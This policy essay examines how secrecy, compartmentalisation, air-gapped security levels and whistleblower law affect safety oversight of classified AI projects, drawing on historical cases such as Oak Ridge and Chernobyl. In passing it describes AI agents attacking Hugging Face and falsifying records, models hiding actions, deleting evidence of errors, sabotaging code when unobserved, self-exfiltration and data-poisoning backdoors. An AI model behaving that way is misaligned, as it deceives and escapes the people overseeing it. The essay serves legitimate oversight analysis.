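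Foreign reviewers need a different solution. Just Security notes that American arms-export rules already allow some transfers to foreign workers who have a clearance from their own government or whom an employer has screened for risky foreign contacts. It proposes a similar approach for AI companies, with light checks for most staff, closer checks for people who test unreleased models, and the strictest checks for the few who could copy the weights. This seems fairer than a ban by nationality, and probably safer, since citizens can steal weights too.

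A similar arrangement could let AISI staff with British clearances examine an American model. This would be harder to arrange for a classified model, because the US government would have to agree to share its secrets with the UK as well as accept British vetting of the staff. The arrangement would also do little for Chinese nationals.

The calculation partly supports the view that a few excellent reviewers are enough. Ten reviewers can reach a 99% chance of finding a flaw if each has about a 37% chance, and deep access can make a reviewer much more effective. Three outside investigators were enough to find the false records after the Hugging Face attack.

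But excellent reviewers can still share a blind spot. If there is a 20% chance that nobody in the cleared group would recognize a flaw, the group has at most an 80% chance of finding it, however skilled its members are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has raised a related worry about leaving AI safety to small secret groups. AI tools might make shared blind spots worse. If all ten reviewers use the same model to read transcripts too long for people to read, they may all miss whatever that model misses.

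## How need-to-know rules hide hazards inside secret programs

A reviewer who gets a clearance and a place in a secret program may still see only one compartment of it. The program's own staff have the same problem, so the program can contain a hazard that nobody knows enough to recognize.

Some hazards depend on two facts that look harmless separately. Suppose one team knows how much of a material a plant keeps in each room, and another team knows what amount is dangerous. Under need-to-know rules, no one can have both facts until someone recognizes that a task requires both. But a person who has only one has little reason to ask for the other, and the official who grants access has little reason to offer it.

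The people who handle the material may also receive a safety rule without the reason for it. They can follow the rule in ordinary conditions, but they cannot judge how serious a violation would be or notice when a new situation has made the rule inadequate. Auditors move between departments and might put the facts together, but managers of a special access program can keep most of them out. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), concern about weak oversight of such programs led Congress to require a report on all of them, and annual notice of new ones, in the defense law for fiscal years 1988 and 1989.

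### Uranium storage at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In 1944, Los Alamos's scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, sent the physicist Richard Feynman to Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant. Officials there lacked the latest safety information, according to Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*.

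Another Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, had already visited and come back alarmed. By Feynman's account, the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons down, which makes them much better at splitting uranium atoms, so a solution of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction with far less material. The plant's staff did not know this and were wheeling containers of uranium solution around the building. A chain reaction there would probably have released a burst of radiation that killed people nearby, rather than causing a nuclear explosion.

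Feynman found that the storage was even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed the boxes on the other side of the wall, as Feynman recalls in a passage quoted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two sets of boxes could act as one. The Army told Feynman not to explain the danger to the plant's employees. He answered that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the employees understood the danger, and the Army relented.

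Secrecy was the main cause of the danger here. Physicists at Los Alamos understood the hazard, and the people at Oak Ridge had acted reasonably on what they knew. The best-known account is Feynman's own, told thirty years later, so some details may be embellished. The solution also depended on Oppenheimer's standing with the Army. A worker at Y-12 who wondered about the boxes could not have threatened to withdraw Los Alamos's approval.

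### Soviet reactors before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design cooled by boiling water. It had a dangerous flaw in its control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow the chain reaction. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Most of them had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and when an operator pulled a rod all the way out, water filled the space beneath the graphite. As the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the reactor briefly sped up. If enough rods were fully out, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power, an effect engineers call a positive scram.

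The designers of the Chernobyl reactor had warnings more than ten years before the explosion. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reprints a Soviet commission's account of what they knew. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials publicly blamed a manufacturing defect, but a ministry commission recognized that the reactor's design was at fault. The institute in charge of the reactor's physics called for a faster shutdown system, which engineers installed only after Chernobyl. Nobody told the managers of the other RBMK plants what had really caused the Leningrad accident.

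Engineers discovered the positive scram in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the unit at Chernobyl that later exploded. This time the chief design organization wrote to all the plants about the problem, saying it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods, out of 211 at the Chernobyl unit. But nobody put the limit into the operating rules or explained the reason for it to the staff, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

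The operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, and they thought this rule was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. The plant's computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the current figure, using equipment about 50 meters from the control desk. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of seven rods, an emergency shutdown would have added to the chain reaction for the first eight seconds. On the night of the accident, the operators broke the 15-rod rule during a test, probably without knowing the exact figure, and then pressed the shutdown button. The IAEA group thought this was probably decisive but could not be certain.

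It is harder to say how much of this was due to secrecy. The group blamed poor communication, weak regulation and a deficient safety culture, in which people throughout the industry gave safety too little priority. It did not list secrecy as such. The 1983 warning also shows that telling people a fact may achieve little if they do not learn why it matters and nobody is required to act on it.

Secrecy probably mattered more after Leningrad, since the operators of other plants could not learn from an accident whose official explanation was false. Digges writes in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that details of the accident are still classified. Some news may have traveled informally. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) write in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* that an engineer from Chernobyl was training at Leningrad at the time, although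 he did not witness the accident. But a colleague's story could not have changed the operating rules.

Also, no outsider had the power to demand the truth. Until 1984, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA group believed that the design flaws "would surely have come to light" in an independent review.

The aftermath of the explosion supports this. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts said the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, and they did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible. But some analysts could not reproduce the published power surge from the effect of steam alone, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest a positive scram publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. Outsiders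 with poor data took about a year to work out what the designers had known since 1983.

### The Navy's A-12 aircraft

The A-12, a planned American attack aircraft, was a special access program from the start. Its failure caused financial losses but no deaths, so it is mainly useful as evidence of how slowly bad news can spread inside a secret program.

In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12 aircraft for at most $4.777 billion, with a first flight in June 1990. As early as August 1989, the Pentagon comptroller's staff warned of possible cost overruns and delays in a draft document, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). That December, the Navy accepted a major design review although the contractors had not finished the work, as GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992) records. When a Pentagon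 working group examined the program in January 1990, the program manager gave it strong assurances about cost.

On April 26, 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the program would continue. The Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion on May 31. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the extra cost, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. The Navy canceled the contract in January 1991.

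Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, investigated how Cheney had been misinformed. He found that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but people had not used them properly. The contractors should have reported the expected overruns, the program manager had misjudged the risks, and a more senior official had failed to pass on what he knew. Beach also recommended action against the contracting officers and resident government auditors at both companies for deficient performance. These auditors had access to the program, so secrecy cannot fully explain their failure.

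Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett also blamed errors of judgment and supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among the causes, along with overoptimistic contractors and Pentagon officials who did not want to challenge their superiors. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1990) quotes the Navy's report as describing an "abiding cultural problem" that could lead to similar incidents.

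This evidence suggests that secrecy mostly coincided with bad management rather than causing it. People in the Pentagon with the authority to act could have read the correct warning, which already existed there. Secrecy may have made the warning easier to ignore, because journalists and rival manufacturers could not compare the Navy's assurances with the comptroller's figures. This is plausible, but unclassified weapons programs also run late and over budget, and their managers also hide these problems.

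### The human radiation experiments

Officials can also use secrecy deliberately to hide a hazard from the people it affects. During and after the Manhattan Project, government-funded doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. The president's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) investigated these and other experiments and reported in 1995.

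ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* describes how officials handled a report on two patients in Chicago. In December 1946, a Manhattan Project medical officer recommended declassifying it. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the project in January 1947, refused. Its declassification officer worried about a "devastating lawsuit" and the resulting publicity. In July 1947, officials at Argonne National Laboratory said that releasing the report would not harm the national interest, but the Commission still withheld it.

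In an April 1947 memo, the Commission turned this attitude into a policy by asking staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). For a time, the staff who applied the policy also counted routine radiation checks on plant workers as human experiments. A month after the memo, an Army colonel said only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body needed to be secret, according to ACHRE.

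In 1945, government doctors did not tell some Oak Ridge laboratory workers that they had kidney disease and other problems, which the doctors suspected radiation had caused. Legal officers were asked in a memo that July what the doctors were obliged to do, according to Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994).

The Commission tried to improve its conduct in 1947, when its general manager required that future experiments offer some hope of benefit to the patient and that the patient consent. The seventeen plutonium injections given before then had all broken both requirements, so the new standards gave the Commission another reason to keep the old reports secret. A fuller report on the injections, finished in 1950, became the basis for plutonium safety procedures at many sites, but the public could not get it until 1971. In 1953 the Defense Department made even its rules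 for human experiments secret, as ACHRE notes, which made it hard for patients to complain when a doctor broke them.

Secrecy after 1947 prevented lawsuits by the patients and objections from other doctors that might have discouraged later abuses, though it could not have caused the injections, which had already taken place. ACHRE recommended that the government compensate people whose participation it had hidden to avoid liability or embarrassment, according to the American Institute of Physics. Today's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would be hard to enforce, because an official who breaks it is unlikely to state the reason in a memo the way the Commission's staff did.

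### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was as secret as Oak Ridge, but Oppenheimer ran it differently. Although the Army isolated the laboratory on a mesa and censored the mail, he held a regular colloquium where scientific staff could hear about the main problems of the whole laboratory. A chemist could recognize a physicist's problem as a familiar one, and anyone present could object to a mistake.

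General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, called dividing knowledge into compartments the heart of security in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He wrote that people should know what they needed for their jobs and nothing else. A spy in one compartment could then reveal only that compartment's secrets. Groves also believed that the rule made people work faster, because it kept them from satisfying their curiosity about other people's problems.

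Groves was right about the risk of spying, since Soviet spies did work at Los Alamos. His argument about efficiency is weaker. Feynman recalled that young technicians in the computing group had been doing calculations without knowing what they were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. They were also gaining experience, which may explain part of the improvement.

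Los Alamos shows that a project can keep secrets from outsiders while sharing them with most of its own scientists. But this openness did not extend beyond the site, which is why the staff at Y-12 needed a visit from Feynman.

### Compartments inside AI laboratories

AI companies have begun to use compartments without a government order. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which sharply limited who could know about certain projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI wanted to protect its technology from spies and competitors, much the same reason Groves had.

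There is little public evidence on whether need-to-know rules have hidden a dangerous model. But signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, can easily be split among departments. The training team may notice that a model cheats on some of its exercises. The deployment team, which looks after models in use, may find that an agent's account of its work does not match what it did. The security team may see an unexplained connection to an outside server. Each team could reasonably blame a bug for what it saw, while someone allowed to see all three observations might suspect that the model was hiding its actions.

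Something similar happened before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI staff twice noticed the agents' message board, but the incident-response leaders did not grasp its significance. No classification rule kept these people apart. They may have been busy or failed to recognize the danger, so removing compartments would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

A classified project would make it harder to connect such observations. Training records could reveal how the government builds its models, deployment logs could reveal military operations, and security alerts could reveal weaknesses in a network's defenses. Officials would have good reason to put each in a separate compartment, and a reviewer admitted to only one might see nothing worth reporting. The project could let a few safety reviewers read all three, but a foreign spy service would then try to recruit those reviewers first.

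## What air gaps and protection against spies do to testing

Besides recruiting a reviewer, a foreign government can steal secrets from an AI project by breaking into its computers, tampering with hardware before delivery or picking up the signals that machines give off. Defenses against these attacks make a model harder to test, though not always as hard as the project's managers might claim.

### What a project has to protect

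A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards or any monitoring. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most people who work with a model never need to read its weights directly.

Algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better, are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. An evaluator learns few of these secrets by only sending queries to a model but may learn many by reading the training records.

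A project also has to guard its safety findings. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps engineers fix those weaknesses, but it would help an attacker just as much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts such knowledge among the risks of giving evaluators deeper access.

The strongest attackers are foreign intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It also plans for insiders, and treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as another kind of insider.

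### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers |
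| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; blocking of suspicious queries |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

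Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies and aims to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a developer would work on an air-gapped network and keep the weights of its most sensitive models in a more tightly closed inner network. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. According to the draft, current commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections.

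RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that developers could build an SL5 facility now with proven technology, including one-way data links. The two probably differ because RAND's facility would only run finished models, while the draft also covers training and research. The fixed software in RAND's facility would be a serious drawback for evaluators, who often change their tests after seeing the first results.

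Developers do not publish ratings, so it is hard to tell which level they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out. Official guidance is also unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, took comments until September 25, 2026 on a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data centers.

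### What each kind of access can establish

Most evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send queries and read the answers. They can prove that a model is capable of a dangerous task by getting the model to perform it, but they cannot prove that it is incapable, because it accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. They also may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

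Evaluators can better estimate a model's full ability when the developer switches off the filters and, if possible, supplies a version that does not refuse requests. Reasoning traces and logs help evaluators tell whether the model failed a task because it could not do it or because it was holding back. These records are not fully reliable, since models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

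Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some models with a small number of new examples. Testing for this is especially relevant to a project that fears theft, because a thief could fine-tune the stolen model in the same way.

An evaluator with the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. The evaluator can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Ordinary queries can only supply examples of it pandering or not. If the activations contain no detectable trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that it does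 not pander.

This example comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also argue that auditors need information about how the developer trained and tested the model, which even the weights do not provide. As evidence that deeper access helps, they point out that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models, whose weights researchers could use.

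That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator with only query access can also try such an attack once someone has found it. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers of language models, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the necessary minimum because it carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since both papers allow for deeper access when the stakes are high enough. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 research on open models by Che and colleagues, in which red-teaming was more effective with access to a model's internal state than with queries alone. Charnock and colleagues suggest the deepest access for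 models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or when a decision to deploy depends on the results. A secret national project could easily meet both conditions.

The table below applies RAND's levels and the SL5 draft to each kind of access. Neither source grades evaluators' access this way, so the entries are inferences about what would remain possible in principle.

| Access | SL1–SL2 | SL3–SL4 | SL5 |
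|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Remote, through an account | Remote, with limits and blocking of suspicious queries | On site, or perhaps through one-way links |
| Queries without safeguards | Remote, through a special account | Remote, if security staff exempt the evaluator from blocking | On site, with an exemption for test prompts |
| Reasoning traces and logs | The developer can send copies | Mostly on the developer's systems | On site; selected extracts may leave |
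| Further training | Through an online service | Through a restricted interface | In the inner network, with approved code |
| Weights | On the developer's servers | Through an interface that hinders copying | In the inner network, under supervision |

### An evaluation on an air-gapped network

No developer or agency seems to have published an account of testing a frontier model on an air-gapped network, so this example is invented, but it uses the rules in the SL5 draft. Three university researchers want to know whether a secret model sabotages the software it writes when it believes nobody is checking. They already have clearances and permission to do the work.

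#### Bringing in the test

The researchers have prepared 500 programming tasks, a scoring program and software that lets the model run commands. On an ordinary computer, this software would download missing components from the internet. The researchers now have to find every component in advance and deliver copies to a staging area physically separate from the project's network. Automated tools scan the copies for malicious content, and staff examine what the tools flag.

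The draft counts jailbreak attempts as prohibited content and expressly applies the rule to evaluation data and prompts. Some of the researchers' tasks are designed to elicit misbehavior from the model, so the screening tools may well block them. Unless the project makes an exception or the researchers write those tasks after they arrive, the screening would remove the most useful part of the test.

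#### Getting staff and computers

The researchers do not have the project's highest trust rating, so someone who does must escort them at all times. The project also needs these people to approve operations on the weights, so an escort may be hard to book. The researchers cannot rent more computing power from a cloud company, so they have to wait for the project's own chips.

#### Running it

Once the test starts, it may run almost as fast as it would elsewhere. The draft allows quick experiments in confined machines outside the inner network, where code does not need a full human review. The researchers can send queries from there and adjust their tasks as they go.

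On the second day, the researchers suspect that the model recognizes the tests, and they want to examine its activations. This requires running code in the inner network, where the draft bans interactive programming. Whenever they change a line, someone has to test and sign the code again. They might normally try ten ideas in an afternoon, but here they may have to wait days to try one.

They would also like an AI model to help them read the transcripts, but they can only use models already on the network, and the most capable of these may be the one they are investigating.

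#### Getting the results out

The hardware limit on data leaving the inner network is meant to make stealing the weights impractically slow. If the weights have size *W* and the project wants sending them all out to take at least time *T*, the limit is *W*/*T*. For 2 terabytes of weights and a time of one year, the limit is about 5.5 gigabytes a day.

A transcript of a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, takes up about 4 megabytes as plain text, so the limit would allow more than 1,300 such transcripts a day. Activations are much larger. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer generates 2 megabytes of activations for every token, so the limit would allow activations for only about 2,700 tokens a day, or roughly 2,000 words of text. The researchers can take out their transcripts but have to analyze the activations inside.

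All of the model's users share this allowance, and a model that does much of a project's research could use it up. To save space, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the inner network. This would be sensible for most users, but the researchers would lose important evidence about whether the sabotage was deliberate.

The researchers still have to get their results off the air-gapped network. In a classified project, officials would probably review the results before the researchers carried them out on approved media. If the researchers have found a phrase that reliably makes the model sabotage code, the officials will probably keep it secret.

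### Unavoidable losses and convenient ones

If a project lets its own staff fine-tune the model on site, fear of theft does not explain why it bars equally trusted outside researchers from doing the same.

At SL5, evaluators cannot take the weights off-site or let the model use the live internet, and they must accept some delay from screening. Ordinary remote access is also too risky. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that nobody has a reliable way to connect a model to the internet without exposing it to theft. Researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

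The number of evaluators may also have to be small. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. If the limit were 30 people, ten outside reviewers would take up a third of the places. Other experts thought such a strict limit unnecessary. Evaluators who need only queries and logs would not count toward it.

Other limits on testing mainly save the developer trouble and have nothing to do with air gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only query access to commercial models, although the public could reach many of those models over the internet. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent testing group, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations take up employees' time and can interfere with a release date.

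A secret project could avoid much of the extra delay by screening the test software before the evaluation period begins and keeping approved copies for the next model. It could also let evaluators read the model's full reasoning inside the building, even if they may take only a summary out. Embedded evaluators and secure enclaves might reduce the losses further.

An air gap could make a project more willing to give evaluators deep access. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators in a secure room can use a model more flexibly than evaluators working remotely, with less risk of a leak. A developer that would never send its weights to a university might let a professor study them on a computer with no outside connection.

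RAND's scheme also relies on outsiders. At SL3 and above, it calls for an elite external team to attack the developer's defenses, with access to designs and code. A project that admits such a team would have trouble arguing that it can never admit outsiders to test for safety. But RAND's measures for SL4 include "preventing third-party access," which a cautious security officer could cite to turn evaluators away.

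### How hardening makes a model safer

Someone worried about a dangerous model also has good reason to want it kept secure. If a foreign government or criminal group steals the weights, it can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer correct or withdraw the stolen copy.

Hardening also hinders sabotage. An attacker who can alter training data might train a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears in its input, and ordinary tests would probably miss this. Screening and signed code make such an attack harder, although Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

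An air gap can also stop a model from making unauthorized outside connections. On an air-gapped network, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have had no ordinary route to the company's computers, and the agent in UK AISI's test could not have reached the public software project.

An air gap would not stop AI agents on the same network from cooperating or falsifying their records. The SL5 draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned models, although many of its defenses against spies would also restrain such models. Air gaps can also fail, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known methods of attack.

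## Whistleblowers in classified AI work

Staff on a secret project may notice dangers that visiting testers miss, but they need a lawful way to report them. Suppose an engineer at an AI company helps run a model on an American intelligence agency's classified network. She finds that the model sometimes deletes evidence of its mistakes. Her managers think this is an ordinary bug, but she thinks the model is hiding its errors.

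A whistleblower would normally start with her supervisor, who might fix the problem in a day. If the supervisor ignores it, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives her a way to report it to Congress. The act covers both government and contractor employees.

### From the inspector general to Congress

Depending on the agency, the engineer can complain in writing to the inspector general of the Defense Department, the Justice Department or the intelligence community as a whole. She may include classified evidence, and under a 2024 amendment she may do so even if she had no authority to see it, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*. That could help in a project divided into compartments, where the best evidence may be in another team's logs. She must still follow the rules on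 storing and removing classified material, so she cannot take the logs home.

The complaint has to raise an "urgent concern", a legal category that the inspector general applies. Once the engineer confirms she wants to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.

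If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the engineer may contact the committees herself. But she must first notify the agency head, and obtain and follow the head's instructions on how to contact them securely.

| Stage | Who can stop or delay the complaint | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a supervisor | The supervisor, by doing nothing | None |
| Urgent-concern test | The inspector general, by ruling that the matter does not qualify | None stated |
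| Credibility decision | The inspector general, whose doubts oblige her to contact Congress herself | 14 days |
| Forwarding to Congress | The agency head, by refusing or missing the deadline | 7 days |
| Direct contact with Congress | The agency head, by withholding security instructions | None |
| Committee inquiry | The committees, by not investigating | None |

The Act bars courts from reviewing what the inspector general or the agency head does at any of these stages. However, the engineer may tell the committees that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it. A committee member can then ask for the complaint, which is probably the engineer's best defense against delay.

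Agency heads also decide for themselves whether a complaint gives them a conflict of interest. If they decide it does, the complaint goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. In October 2026, President Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America ahead in AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A warning about a secret model could therefore go to the official responsible for promoting American AI.

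### Whether misalignment is an urgent concern

The Act defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. Lying to Congress about such an activity and retaliating against someone who reported an urgent concern also qualify. The definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters."

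There seems to be no public ruling on whether misalignment qualifies. The definition helps the engineer in one respect, because a deficiency does not have to be illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many other laws protect only people who report violations. Most of the risks that worry AI researchers do not involve breaking the law.

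Still, the inspector general has to decide whether the deficiency is serious, and two competent researchers can disagree about that after reading the same logs. The engineer would probably do better to report the deleted records than her theory of why the model deleted them. If managers have falsely told Congress that the model passed all its tests, she could report that too. But if she accepts their description of the model and only thinks they are taking too much risk, the inspector general could call that a policy disagreement.

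The model must also be part of an intelligence activity, and one that plans military supply routes might not be, even on a classified network. A separate law protects defense contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and lets them sue over retaliation if the inspector general does not give them a remedy. That law largely excludes intelligence work, so two engineers at the same company could have quite different rights if only one of them works on an intelligence project.

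### Protection from retaliation

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a route to Congress but provides no remedy for someone who loses a job for using it. Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued by Barack Obama in 2012, and later laws partly fill this gap. Under the directive, the agency's inspector general must review an allegation of reprisal, and the employee can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Contractors had weaker protection until early 2018, when Congress passed legislation to address the gaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018). Employees and contractors still depend mostly on the executive branch to enforce these rules, and generally cannot take a reprisal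 claim to court.

An agency can also end the engineer's work on the project by suspending her clearance. The law forbids doing this in retaliation, but courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. If her employer has no unclassified work for her, she may lose her job without being formally punished.

A whistleblower's lawyer may need a clearance too. The Trump administration revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who represents intelligence whistleblowers. In December 2025, a federal judge ordered the government to restore it and called the revocation "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025). The Justice Department argues that courts have no authority to review such decisions, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* reports.

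### Complaints withheld in 2019 and 2025

In August 2019, an intelligence employee complained about a phone call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to announce an investigation of Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) disagreed that it was urgent, because the call was not part of an intelligence activity under the authority of the director of national intelligence. The director therefore did not have to send the complaint to Congress, and at first he withheld it. It came out within weeks under public pressure and helped start Trump's first impeachment.

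In 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. That should prevent the Justice Department from overruling an inspector general in the same way, but it does not stop an agency head from delaying.

In spring 2025, another intelligence employee alleged that officials had restricted a secret report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The complaint accused Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of wrongdoing. In June, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, ruled that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. A few days later, she found the first allegation not credible and remained unsure about the second. The employee's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026)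 say their client learned of this second ruling only in February 2026, although the law requires notice within three days.

The employee still had the right to go to Congress, and asked for security instructions on June 6. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office then asked Gabbard's office for them at least monthly. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* lists several reasons for the delay, including a 43-day government shutdown and a change of lawyers. Secrecy also contributed, as clearance problems kept Gabbard's own general counsel from seeing the complaint until December 1, and White House lawyers then considered whether to claim executive privilege.

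On February 2, 2026, the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, hand-carried the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who oversee intelligence. They had to return it after reading it. Three weeks later, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees said the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees. They also said the complaint was heavily redacted and the government was withholding the intelligence report behind it (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard's general counsel had pointed out that the law set no deadline for the instructions.

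AP's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied causing any delay and called the complaint baseless. The Republican chairman of the House committee read the complaint and agreed that it was not credible. They may be right about this complaint, but the same eight-month delay would be disastrous if a complaint concerned a dangerous model already in use.

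### Dismissals of inspectors general

The outcome can also depend on who is inspector general. Fox told Congress that he would probably have ruled the 2025 complaint not urgent, in which case it would never have reached lawmakers, as Newsday notes. He was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence before he took the job.

Only the president can remove the intelligence community's inspector general, and must give the congressional intelligence committees written reasons 30 days beforehand, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). This offers little security in practice, since Trump announced in April 2020 that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who had handled the Ukraine complaint.

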